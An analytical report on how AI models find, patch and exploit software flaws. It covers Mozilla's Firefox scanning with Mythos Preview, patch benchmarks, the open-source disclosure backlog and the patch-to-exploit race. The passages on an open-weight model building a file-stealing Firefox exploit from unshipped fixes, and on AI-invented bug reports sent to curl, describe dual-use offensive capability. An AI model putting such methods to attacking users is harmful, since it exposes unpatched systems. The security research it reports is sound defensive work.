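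Mozilla then built its own scanning system, described in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Its earlier trials with GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, in which the models only read the code, had produced too many false alarms to be practical. In the new system, the model can also write and run a test for each suspected bug, which filters out mistaken suspicions. Mozilla ran many copies in parallel, each on its own virtual machine and searching one file. The core instruction told the model little more than that this part of the code had a bug, and that it should find the bug and build a test that triggers it. Mozilla also needed a good deal of conventional supporting software to choose files, remove duplicates, assess severity and track fixes, much of it specific to Firefox. Once this was in place, it was easy to replace Opus 4.6 with an early version of Mythos Preview.

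Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month throughout 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. The April total also includes 41 bugs that outsiders reported and 111 more that Mozilla found itself. About a third of those 111 were found by Mythos Preview in other releases, a third by other models, and a third by older techniques such as fuzzing. Mozilla's AI system therefore found roughly 345 of the 423. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

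An attacker could not necessarily use each of these 423 flaws to take over a computer. Mozilla rates a bug as high severity by the kind of crash it causes and generally doesn't check whether anyone could build an exploit from it. Firefox also runs each website in a sandbox, a process with restricted powers, so an attacker usually needs a second flaw to escape the sandbox. When Ben Asher and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 to exploit the flaws they had reported, it succeeded with two after several hundred attempts costing about $4,000. Those exploits worked only in a test environment without the sandbox.

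Human researchers had escaped the sandbox several times by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. Mozilla had responded by freezing the prototypes by default rather than repairing each case. Its logs show that the models repeatedly tried this route and failed. A design decision like that also protects code not yet written, a benefit that counts of discovered bugs don't measure.

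### Evidence from before release

Almost all of the Firefox work scanned code that had already been released. Mozilla calls the flaws latent, and the twelve reports it chose to publish include one flaw that was 15 years old and another that was 20. The results are direct evidence that scanning existing code is worthwhile, but only indirect evidence about catching flaws before release.

Sceptics and optimists both seem to accept, up to a point, that a model able to spot a mistake in 20-year-old code can presumably spot the same mistake in new code. New code might be easier to check, because fuzzing hasn't yet removed its simple errors. But some flaws don't exist when the code is written. For example, no scan in 2011 could have reported Copy Fail.

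Mozilla said in the spring of 2026 that it intended to scan each change as it was added to the shared code, and that it expected this to work at least as well as scanning file by file. In November, Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) reported in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that the team was still using frontier models to find and fix security bugs, but they gave no figure for flaws stopped before release. Such figures will probably stay scarce. Vulnerabilities in released software often get a CVE, a public identification number, but flaws fixed before release normally don't, so the successes of early review barely appear in public statistics. The age of flaws found later would be a better sign. If review of new code works, those flaws should increasingly date from before the review began.

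The numbers for recent releases cannot settle this question. Firefox 158, released on 13 October, patched 77 flaws, according to eSecurity Planet's *Firefox 158 Patches 77 Flaws, Including Sandbox Escapes* (2026). Firefox 159 followed two weeks later with 167 CVEs, 108 of them high severity and none critical, according to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026). These counts are not comparable with those from spring, because Mozilla used to group bugs that it found internally and now publishes a separate advisory for each memory-safety bug. Three CVEs in Firefox 150, for example, covered 316 bugs. Braun and Kerschbaumer warn against using CVE counts as a measure of security at all. If each CVE in the two October releases stands for one bug, the releases fixed 244 bugs, which is well below the April total but about ten times that of a normal month in 2025, so the supply of bugs had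 not run out.

### Whether the flaws run out

Mozilla drew a very optimistic conclusion from its April results. *The zero-days are numbered* argues that attackers have had the advantage because finding the subtler flaws took scarce human experts a long time. No maker could afford enough experts to cover a whole browser, whereas an attacker could spend months looking for a single bug. Once a machine can find the same flaws as an expert, every flaw becomes cheap to find and the attacker's patience is no longer an advantage. In terms of the table, the search moves from sparse to dense. Mozilla had seen no kind of flaw that people can find and Mythos Preview can't, nor any that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. It doubts that future models will uncover entirely new kinds, because people design software like Firefox in modules that they can reason about. "The defects are finite,"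 Mozilla concludes, and defenders can now hope to find all of them.

Anthropic was optimistic in March for a different reason. Ben Asher and colleagues wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them, which gave defenders the advantage. They expected the gap to close before long, and it did when Mythos Preview could build working exploits from Firefox patches. The advantage they described depended on the skills of one model, so it was never structural. Mozilla's argument could hold even if attackers and defenders had equally capable models, which makes it the more important of the two.

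Knowing that the number of defects is finite doesn't help Mozilla much, though, because what matters is how many remain, and each stronger search of Firefox has turned up more. The first scan found 22 flaws, only about one in thirteen of the total from that scan and the April scan combined. Part of the difference was effort, since Mozilla's system was larger and better adapted to the code. But a maker that had stopped after the first scan would have been near the top of the table while perhaps believing it was near the bottom. Mozilla said after the April release that it had not found all the latent bugs.

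In November OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security research. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026) reports that the model had helped find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox. InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) adds that it showed another 30 known bugs to be more serious than people had thought. It is unclear whether Mythos Preview missed the 81 flaws or programmers had added them since April. The first possibility would count against Mozilla's optimism, and the second would suggest that review of new code was missing serious flaws.

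A fairly simple test would be to give GPT-6 Cyber the version of Firefox from before the April fixes, with no hints, and count how many of Mythos Preview's 180 high-severity flaws it finds. If it found 80% of them, a rough estimate would be that it finds 80% of all the high-severity flaws in that version. That estimate would probably be too high, because two models tend to find the same easy flaws.

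Improvements in models also weaken the maker's head start. A maker can review a release only with the models that exist at the time, while attackers can go on examining it for as long as people use it. Suppose the maker's model finds 900 of 1,000 flaws before release and the maker fixes them. If attackers get a model a year later that finds those 900 and 90 more, they have 90 flaws they can use. The maker should scan again with the newer model, but by then it is fixing software that people have already installed. One thorough review before release would be enough only if models stopped getting much better at finding flaws.

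### New software and old software

In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, published on his blog in April 2026, Bruce Schneier expects AI to favour defenders for new software, because tools that find and repair vulnerabilities can become a normal part of writing it. The software would still have vulnerabilities, but it could be free of any that are easy to find. He is less hopeful about existing software, because much of it has no security team and some devices, such as cheap internet-connected cameras, can't accept updates.

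A simple calculation supports him. If a program has 1,000 old flaws and its programmers add 50 new ones a year, perfect review of new code keeps out the 50 but leaves the 1,000. The total then falls only as fast as people find the old flaws or replace the code containing them. Replacement is slow. Mozilla has been a leader in adopting Rust, a programming language that rules out many common memory errors before a program runs, yet it says it cannot stop everything to rewrite decades of C++. As a result, a single program often contains both new and old code. Firefox now ships new code every two weeks on top of code from twenty years ago.

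AI also changes how much new code there is. Schneier expects people to have AI write small programs on demand and often throw them away afterwards, which he calls instant software. He thinks it has some protection because outsiders usually can't get a copy to analyse, and short-lived programs give attackers little time. But plenty of it will stay on networks for years. When he wrote, he considered AI-written code generally full of vulnerabilities, both because the models wrote insecure code and because many of their users knew nothing about security. Those users are also software makers, and they are the least likely to scan their code before running it.

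Developers who use AI to write more code of the same quality must catch a larger share of its flaws to keep the number they release from rising. If a release brings 100 new flaws and review catches 90%, ten get through. If AI helps the same team write ten times as much code, review has to catch 99% to keep the number at ten. In their long-run forecast, Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the defence to win if it can find the great majority of flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones. AI may also learn to write cleaner code, and Schneier thinks that reliably secure AI-written code would be an enormous advantage for defenders. Mozilla worries in a footnote that AI-written programs could become too complicated for people to understand, so that the complexity of the bugs grows at least as fast as the ability to find them. Its confidence that models will not discover strange new kinds of flaw depends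 on people still being able to follow the code.

Schneier suggests putting an AI system in front of old software that nobody can repair, to inspect incoming data and block attacks. He considers this less transformative than fixing the code, and an attacker who gets past the filter can still exploit the flaw.

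## Writing and checking fixes automatically

A repair, unlike a filter, removes the flaw from every copy that gets the new version. Repair is also where makers and attackers differ most clearly, which is the basis of another claimed advantage:

1. Removing a flaw for all users takes a change to the official code.
2. Only the maker can make or accept that change.
3. AI makes correct changes much quicker and cheaper to produce.
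4. Makers therefore gain something from AI that attackers with the same model do not.

The first two premises hold for most software. The third depends on how much of a repair AI can do and how often the result is right.

### From a suspected flaw to an accepted fix

A repair has roughly six steps, and AI now has a part in all of them.

| Step | What AI does | What still waits for people |
|---|---|---|
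| Reproduce the flaw | Builds and runs an input that triggers it | Flaws that appear only in a particular live system |
| Judge its severity | Gives a first rating | Deciding whether attackers could realistically use it |
| Find the cause | Traces the failure back through the code | Some causes far from where the program fails |
| Write a change | Writes one, often in under an hour | Choices about how the product should behave |
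| Test the change | Reruns the triggering input and the project's own tests | Checking whatever the tests don't cover |
| Get it accepted | Attaches the change to a private report | The maintainer's decision and the release |

Much of this work is equally useful to an attacker. Reproducing a flaw is the start of writing an exploit, and attackers can use severity ratings to choose which flaws to exploit. An attacker with the same model can do at least part of every step except getting a change accepted, which is the step where AI does the least. The maker's structural advantage therefore depends heavily on people having time to read and approve what AI produces.

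### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest competition so far for systems that find and repair software flaws on their own was the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, held from 2023 to 2025. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. The organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs written in C and Java, and made most of them by hand so that the models could not have seen the fixes in training. Some tasks covered a whole program and others a recent change to one. Each team had $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of credit for AI models. A correct patch earned up to six points, and proof that a flaw existed earned up to two. Late submissions earned less, and a high rate of wrong submissions reduced a team's score.

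The teams in the final together found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Many accounts still repeat figures of 77% and 61%, which come from an early count of 70 planted flaws that DARPA later corrected. Patches in the final took 45 minutes on average. In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%.

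DARPA also gave an average cost of $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful submission as a task, including proof of a flaw or a correct verdict on someone else's report, so $152 is not the average cost of a fix. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one of them patched. That figure is too high as an estimate for a single maker, because it includes the cost of finding the flaws and of seven teams repeating each other's work.

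Many of the failures had mundane causes. One program took up about a terabyte of disk space once compiled, which probably caused two of the leading systems to fail. Other failures had more to do with the limits of the technology. Seven of the Java flaws went unpatched, and four of those were infinite loops. A program stuck in a loop doesn't crash, so there are few clues about where the mistake is.

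After the final, DARPA paid the teams to try their systems on important software already in use. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities by March 2026.

### Repair tools in 2026

The large AI companies now sell or give away tools that do similar work. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced CodeMender in October 2025. Over the previous six months, projects had accepted 72 of its fixes. Google has since turned CodeMender from a research tool into a managed product, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*. Google has also connected it to OSS-Fuzz, the company's free service for fuzzing open-source software.

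*From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) describes how OSS-Fuzz and CodeMender work together. OSS-Fuzz finds an input that crashes a program. CodeMender receives the source code and the details of the crash, explores several possible causes in parallel, and writes a patch. The system then checks that the patched program compiles, no longer crashes on that input, and still passes its tests. For now, Google's engineers also review the patches before maintainers see them. The service covers only memory errors in C and C++, and Google sends nothing to projects whose rules forbid AI-written code.

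OpenAI's equivalent, Codex Security, also finds flaws, tries to confirm them and proposes fixes. The Hacker News (2026) reported in March that Codex Security had scanned 1.2 million code changes in 30 days and found 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity problems. These figures don't include how many of the proposed fixes developers accepted. Anthropic sells a comparable tool called Claude Security.

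### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

A patch can stop a crash and pass all of a project's existing tests but still be bad. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet et al., 2026) gives an example from plexus-utils, a library that unpacks archives such as zip files. A malicious archive could write files outside the folder the user had chosen. In 2016 the developers added a check that each file's destination began with the folder's name. That stopped the reported attack, but if the chosen folder was called "target", an attacker could still write to a neighbouring folder called "target_EVIL", because its name also begins with "target". The project fixed this in 2025.

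Another kind of bad patch removes the flaw along with something users need. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes a bug in PHP's "range" function, which lists the values between two endpoints. The function crashed if one endpoint was a list. A cautious patch could reject any pair of endpoints that weren't both text. This would stop the crash and pass PHP's old tests, but it would break websites that legitimately combine a number with text. Only a new test, which PHP's developers wrote alongside their own fix, catches this breakage.

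AI agents also tend to put the repair where the program crashed, even when the mistake is elsewhere. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from mruby, a compact version of the Ruby language. The compiler passed badly packed data to the component that runs programs, causing it to crash. An agent added a check at the point of the crash but left the compiler as it was, and a similar command still triggered the flaw.

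To measure how common such patches are, Shen and colleagues built 213 tasks from known flaws in C and C++ programs. They had found that about a quarter of agents' patches on an older benchmark nearly copied the developers' fixes, probably from training data, so they moved the flaws into newer versions of the programs and changed the surrounding code. They then tested each patch on many related inputs, both harmful and harmless.

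| Agent and model | Stops the original crash | Stops related crashes too | Also preserves normal behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |

General coding agents now beat Atlantis, the system that won the AI Cyber Challenge, even when Atlantis uses newer models. About one in six of the Codex patches that stopped the original crash still failed on a related input, and a larger share broke or changed something that should have kept working. Sixty-seven of the tasks remained unsolved by any agent, and raising the budget from $5 to $25 per task barely helped.

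These rates are probably too pessimistic for ordinary flaws. Shen and colleagues deliberately chose cases in which the correct repair lies outside the functions that were running when the program crashed. They also required the patched program's output to match that of their own reference fix, which may rule out some acceptable alternatives. But wrong patches were also common for the AI Cyber Challenge's flaws, which weren't chosen this way. When Zhang and colleagues had experts read patches that had passed every automatic check, 38% of those from Claude Code and 46% of those from a simpler agent were wrong. The two top-scoring teams did better, at 16% and 21%. The models in that test date from 2025.

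It is less clear whether better models are solving the problem. Le and colleagues found that newer models did only slightly better than older ones on the tests developers had written for their own fixes. In Shen and colleagues' results, the same agent's score rose from 42% to 58% when GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-5, even though the share of original crashes it stopped barely changed. A maker who checked only the original crash would have missed most of this improvement.

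It is more useful to compare AI patches with human patches than with perfect ones, and human patches often fail too. In a small pilot for *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), people working without AI made 16 repair attempts. Seven succeeded, two were "fake fixes" and five ran out of time. Iranmanesh and colleagues compared Claude Code's patches with official fixes for 101 known vulnerabilities. The AI patches blocked 78% of the test attacks that the official fixes stop, and 42% of a separate set that the official fixes miss.

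The same study shows how a software maker can use attacking skill to repair its programs. One agent patches the program and another attacks the result. Each new attack that works becomes a test that later patches must pass. In 41% of runs, the attacker found a new way in after the patch had blocked the original one. Repeating the cycle raised the two figures above to 85% and 62.5%.

Attackers can check their work more easily than defenders, though. An exploit has to work only once, and running it shows whether it does, whereas a patch has to hold against inputs that nobody has tried. Attackers would keep this advantage even if both sides had equally capable models.

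### From 23,019 candidates to 75 patches

Even a perfect patch does nothing until somebody accepts it. The best public record of how reported flaws fare comes from Anthropic, which used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives these figures for 22 May:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws of any severity | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
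| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Of those, valid | 1,587 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Of those, patched | 75 |

Most of the narrowing happened before maintainers were involved. People had checked 1,752 of the model's 6,202 findings and had not yet examined the other 4,450, so those were not known to be false alarms. Of the findings they checked, 1,587 (91%) were valid flaws, but only 62% were confirmed as high or critical severity. The 530 flaws reported to maintainers include 175 that Anthropic sent without checking, at some maintainers' request, so the 530 are not simply a subset of the 1,587.

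Seventy-five patches out of 530 is 14%. Anthropic offered three explanations: it was early in the 90 days that its policy normally allows before details become public, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the maintainers were overloaded. Anthropic also said a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only flaws already patched, so it leaves out the slowest cases.

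Later figures allow a test of the first explanation. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the May totals for flaws of every severity, and Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) gives those for 2 November.

| All severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
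| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share patched doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number waiting tripled. By November, more than five months after May, the 90 days had long passed for everything in the first column. Even if all 629 patches had gone to flaws reported by 22 May, they would cover only 39% of those flaws, so an early date can't explain most of the gap.

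The figures overstate the gap. More than 3,200 of the November reports went out without an independent check, and some will be false alarms that need no patch. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company removed many duplicate reports from the November totals, so the May count probably included some too. Unannounced fixes are also still hard to count. But maintainers had replied to 3,635 of the reports, about 71%, so most had been read.

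Findings also wait before they reach maintainers. By November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings as valid but had passed only 1,862 to maintainers. Some of the rest were already known or not worth fixing, and others were waiting because nobody had the capacity to report them.

### Companies that fixed their own code

Anthropic released Claude Security to business customers in the spring of 2026. In the first three weeks, customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, or about 100 a day. Between May and November, open-source maintainers patched the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them at a rate of about three a day.

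Anthropic's explanation, that the companies were fixing their own code, is plausible. A company that scans its own program doesn't have to write a report for strangers, wait for a reply or convince a volunteer that the problem is serious. The person who runs the scan may be able to approve the change the same afternoon.

The comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to ownership. Anthropic didn't say how many companies took part, how many flaws they found but didn't fix, how serious the 2,100 were, or whether the patches were correct. Internal business software has probably had less scrutiny than well-known open-source projects, so it may contain more flaws that are easy to find and fix. The companies also chose to look for flaws, whereas the maintainers received reports they mostly hadn't asked for.

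Open-source maintainers can change their code as freely as companies can change theirs, but many lack paid time to do it. Firefox is open source too, and Mozilla could repair it quickly because it had more than 100 people to work on the fixes. So quick repair seems to require the right to change the code, and having staff who can use that right seems to matter at least as much.

### Reports that maintainers have to read

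Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed more time to design patches. By then, many had spent a year or more dealing with worse reports. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data transfer tool with many billions of installations. His *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) describes a typical bad report, which named a function that didn't exist and included an invented record of the crash. Disproving such claims many times a day was exhausting, and on 1 February 2026 the project stopped paying for reports. In March, Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) described the same problem more widely, but also noted that one company's AI agent had found three real flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

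Then the reports to curl got better, but the workload did not shrink. Stenberg says the reports are now mostly polished and technically correct, but often wrong about whether a bug is a security problem. Several people run the same tools and report the same bug. Each report takes hours to days to assess, and good ones take longer than bad ones because nobody can dismiss them at a glance.

Stenberg adds that once his team has confirmed a flaw, fixing it is usually quick. If curl is typical, a tool that writes patches saves maintainers the quicker part of the job, and they would gain more from one that reliably identified which reports matter. Anthropic, however, heard from maintainers who needed time to design patches. Both accounts may be right, since the hard step will differ between projects. In *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), CNCF, the foundation that hosts many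 open-source cloud projects, expects that as each step speeds up, the next will become the bottleneck.

AI-written patches can also add to maintainers' workload. Maintainers have to read strangers' patches with particular care because many plausible ones are wrong. Zorz (2026) reports a warning that coding tools are creating review work for projects that often have no reliable funding (*AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*).

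One response is to sort the findings before maintainers see them. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. This spares the maintainers, but someone still has to check the findings, and six projects is far fewer than the 680 that Anthropic alone has contacted. CNCF asks companies to pay for this work or lend projects their own experts.

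An attacker with 1,000 candidate flaws can try to exploit the ten most promising and ignore the rest, while a conscientious maintainer has to consider every one.

### Which flaws suit automatic repair

In *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security), Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan sort flaws by how hard they are to find, verify and patch. They expect AI to favour defence eventually, mainly where flaws are easy to verify and patch.

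| Kind of system | Finding | Verifying | Patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web applications hosted in the cloud | Can be hard | Easy | Easy |
| Connected appliances and industrial equipment | Easy | Fairly easy | Hard or impossible |
| Large systems of many interacting services | Easy in the code | Hard | Varies |

They also count phones and web browsers among the systems that are easy to verify and patch. Mozilla's results fit this well, because Mozilla can check a suspected memory error by seeing whether it crashes the browser, and can ship a new version within weeks.

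Almost all the evidence on automatic repair comes from flaws that tools can reproduce and test automatically. Shen and colleagues kept only programs that they could compile, fuzz and test automatically, and the AI Cyber Challenge dropped five tasks from its scoring because they lacked the code needed for fuzzing. An agent that repairs 59% of hard memory errors may not do as well on a fault that appears only when thousands of cloud services interact, because the tools might not be able to reproduce the fault, and without that they can't test whether a patch works.

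Better patches don't help equipment that nobody can update, and an attacker's AI can still search it for flaws. Schneier and Raghavan recommend keeping such devices behind restrictive firewalls. They expect there may be a few years of constant hacks before continuous patching becomes normal.

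## Getting fixes installed before attackers use them

A fix protects an operator only after the operator installs it. Until then, the published fix may leave that operator worse off, because attackers can study it to find the flaw in the old version. Anyone can use standard programming tools to list every line that differs between two versions of a program. If the new version checks the length of a message and the old one doesn't, a reader can guess that an overlong message could harm the old one. Withholding the source code makes the comparison harder but does not prevent it. Anthropic also got working exploits from patches for Windows, whose source code isn't public.

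Publishing a fix can therefore expose users who haven't installed it. An unpatched Linux server was safe from Copy Fail only because nobody knew about the flaw, and it lost that protection once the fix was in the public code. As AI helps makers repair more old flaws, they publish more of these hints. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026), a senior executive at Google Cloud, expects AI to eventually make code harder to exploit than ever. But deSouza also sees a "critical window of risk" while makers harden the software already in use.

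### A worked example

Suppose that half of the remaining users install a fix every ten days. After t days, the share of users still exposed is

(1/2)^(t/10)

Suppose the share of users who haven't installed a fix halves every 10 days. If attackers need 30 days to build an exploit, 12.5% of users are still exposed when it is ready. If they need one day, about 93% are exposed, more than seven times as many, even though the fix is just as good and users install it just as quickly.

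The outcome depends on how fast users update relative to how fast attackers move. If attackers become thirty times faster, users must also become thirty times faster to get back to 12.5%, which means half of those who haven't yet updated must do so every eight hours.

| Time in which half of the remaining users update | Exposed if the exploit takes 30 days | Exposed if it takes 1 day |
|---|---|---|
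| 10 days | 12.5% | 93% |
| 2 days | Less than 0.01% | 71% |
| 8 hours | Practically nobody | 12.5% |

Making updates five times faster (first row to second) only reduces initial exposure to a one-day exploit from 93% to 71%. The benefit is larger on day ten, when half of the slower users are still exposed, compared with 3% of the faster ones.

The example understates users' exposure because it assumes that everyone eventually updates. If a tenth of users never do, 21% are exposed to the 30-day exploit and 94% to the one-day exploit, and the share exposed never falls below 10%.

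### CSET's model of the race

Lohn and Krystal Jackson modelled this race more fully in a 2022 report for CSET. In their model, patches and exploits both have to be developed and then spread to computers around the world. They chose the delay at each stage to match historical data. Defenders usually had a head start, because about 80% of vulnerabilities had a patch ready on the day they were disclosed. Even for the rest, software makers tended to write patches faster than attackers wrote exploits.

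Writing patches faster would therefore have helped little, since installing them was the slow part. Lohn and Jackson estimated that a fivefold speed-up in adoption would cut the peak number of exposed vulnerabilities by about 25%. They also expected far fewer exposed computers after 100 days, giving the reduction as 400%. A reduction can't exceed 100%, so they presumably mean that the slower pace leaves five times as many computers exposed. They describe their models as highly uncertain and mainly useful for making assumptions explicit.

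AI has since had the most effect on the time it takes to write an exploit, which Ablon and Bogart put at about three weeks in 2017. GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild* describes an attacker who used AI on 31 August 2026 to develop and test exploits for two flaws in PaperCut, a print-management program. The campaign reached 440 servers in 48 countries, with 11 organisations reached in 26 seconds. Ezra and Zhang (2026), in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, an essay for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, add that the flaws had been public for four days and that the attacker went from an empty workspace to the first victim in under four hours. The attacker used a cheap open-weight model, and about half of the victims were schools.

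In that case, getting started took the attacker longer than any other step. If PaperCut's users had received a fix on the first day and installed it at the pace in the worked example, about three quarters of them would still have been exposed after four days.

AI has also made patches faster to write, but in Lohn and Jackson's model that stage was already fast enough. The adoption delay comes from operators, and Ezra and Zhang conclude from 23 years of data that it has not shrunk. Lohn and Jackson's advice to favour improving how patches are installed over how they are written looks stronger now than it did in 2022. However, attackers can now work from a fix before its official release, so their 80% head start looks less dependable, at least for open-source software.

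### Firefox fixes that nobody could install yet

Mozilla adds security fixes to Firefox's public code before it releases the version that contains them. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) notes that Mozilla labels these fixes as ordinary improvements and leaves out the details of the flaws. Even diligent users cannot install the fixes during this part of the patch gap.

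Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, tested whether a freely available model could exploit security flaws whose fixes were public but had not yet shipped. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes their experiment with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. The researchers gave the model a version of Firefox, some simple tools and the information that was public on the day that version came out, and told it to look for fixes that had not yet shipped. The model then worked alone and had to identify which of the many code changes repaired security flaws. To succeed, it had to produce a web page that took a file from the computer of anyone who opened it.

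GLM 5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest attempt took 12.

The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including building a realistic offline environment and running early tests. An attacker would have to do some of this preparation too, but only once, and could then target a browser with 200 million users.

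In the attacks on the most recent versions, GLM 5.3 had to combine a flaw from the patch gap with a second, unpublished flaw to get past the browser's other protections. The researchers reported the second flaw to Mozilla, which repaired it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. That should make the next attack of this kind harder, since an attacker will need another flaw to fill the same role. But GLM 5.3, a cheap model, found the second flaw on its own, and browser makers can't prevent such discoveries by being more discreet about their fixes.

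Ament and colleagues also spent around $100,000 on similar attacks against Google's Chrome browser, but these failed. They don't consider the failure strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. They also make no claim about whether open-weight models favour attack or defence overall.

The researchers presented their work as a security exercise, and none of the companies that ran GLM 5.3 for them blocked or refused it. Refusals would have given limited protection anyway, since attackers can run an open-weight model themselves. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities, so by the autumn many more people could exploit patch gaps that only a few could exploit in the spring.

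### A rumour can be enough

An attacker may not need to see the fix to find the flaw. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, relays an account from August by Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the compiler for the programming language OCaml. Madhavapeddy found that his AI agents could track down a flaw when he knew only roughly what it was about. He could have exploited it well before the public patch was available.

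Open-source projects usually handle serious flaws under an embargo, in which the few people who know about them agree to say nothing until a fix is ready. The programmer Simon Willison commented that finding flaws at this speed seems incompatible with embargoes. Information has always leaked a little, through chat channels or a sudden burst of activity by the relevant developers. Those leaks mattered less when an attacker with a vague hint still had weeks of work to do. One of Schneier's readers argued that any warning that didn't help attackers would now be too vague to be useful.

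This is one case, and an expert programmer gave the instructions. But the account fits the results from Windows and Firefox, in which models found flaws with much less guidance than people used to need. Dedicated tools are also starting to appear for the more conventional method of working from a patch to an exploit. In November, *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reported that Google had uncovered an AI framework designed to do this. This suggests that the method has spread beyond research groups, though it doesn't show how often the tool works.

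### How many flaws attackers use

Attackers still ignore nearly all published flaws. The most useful recent figures come from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). The group's data run from January 2025 to August 2026, according to Markovic's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026).

| | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
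|---|---|---|
| Flaws seen in real attacks | 127 | 141 |
| The same, per month | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Zero-days used, per month | 8 | 11 |
| Exploited flaws that Google rated high risk | 28 | 75 |

Disclosures also grew quickly. August 2026 brought 10,740 new flaws, more than twice January's 5,045. Google saw attackers use just 0.23% of the year's newly disclosed flaws.

Google's researchers suspect that most of the growth came from n-days, possibly because attackers find it easier to have AI analyse patches and announcements than to search for new flaws. This roughly fits the counts. Attackers used seven more flaws a month in 2026 than in 2025, about three of them zero-days and about four n-days. Greig (2026), in *Google*, quotes the group as attributing the rise to fast, targeted use of high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days". The evidence for AI's role is still circumstantial,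 because the counts don't show how attackers built each exploit.

In one case Google describes, an AI research agent from the company Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust, a remote-access tool that hospitals use. But one group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more were doing so within a week. Half of the flaws that Google thinks AI discovered let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Google attributes this largely to researchers pointing their agents at important systems, where attackers also look for flaws.

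*Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports a more reassuring figure from VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, and quotes one of its researchers as saying that AI is helping vulnerability research more than exploitation for now. Whether that lasts depends on why attackers ignore so many flaws. Ezra and Zhang cite the common estimate that only about 6% of published vulnerabilities have ever been exploited. This is higher than Google's 0.23% at least partly because it covers many years instead of a few months. Timothée Chauvin of Epoch AI attributes most of the rest to attackers not having had enough time. If he is right, AI removes their main constraint. Faster exploit development will change less if most of the flaws are useless to attackers, or if a few good ones already get them into every system they want to reach.

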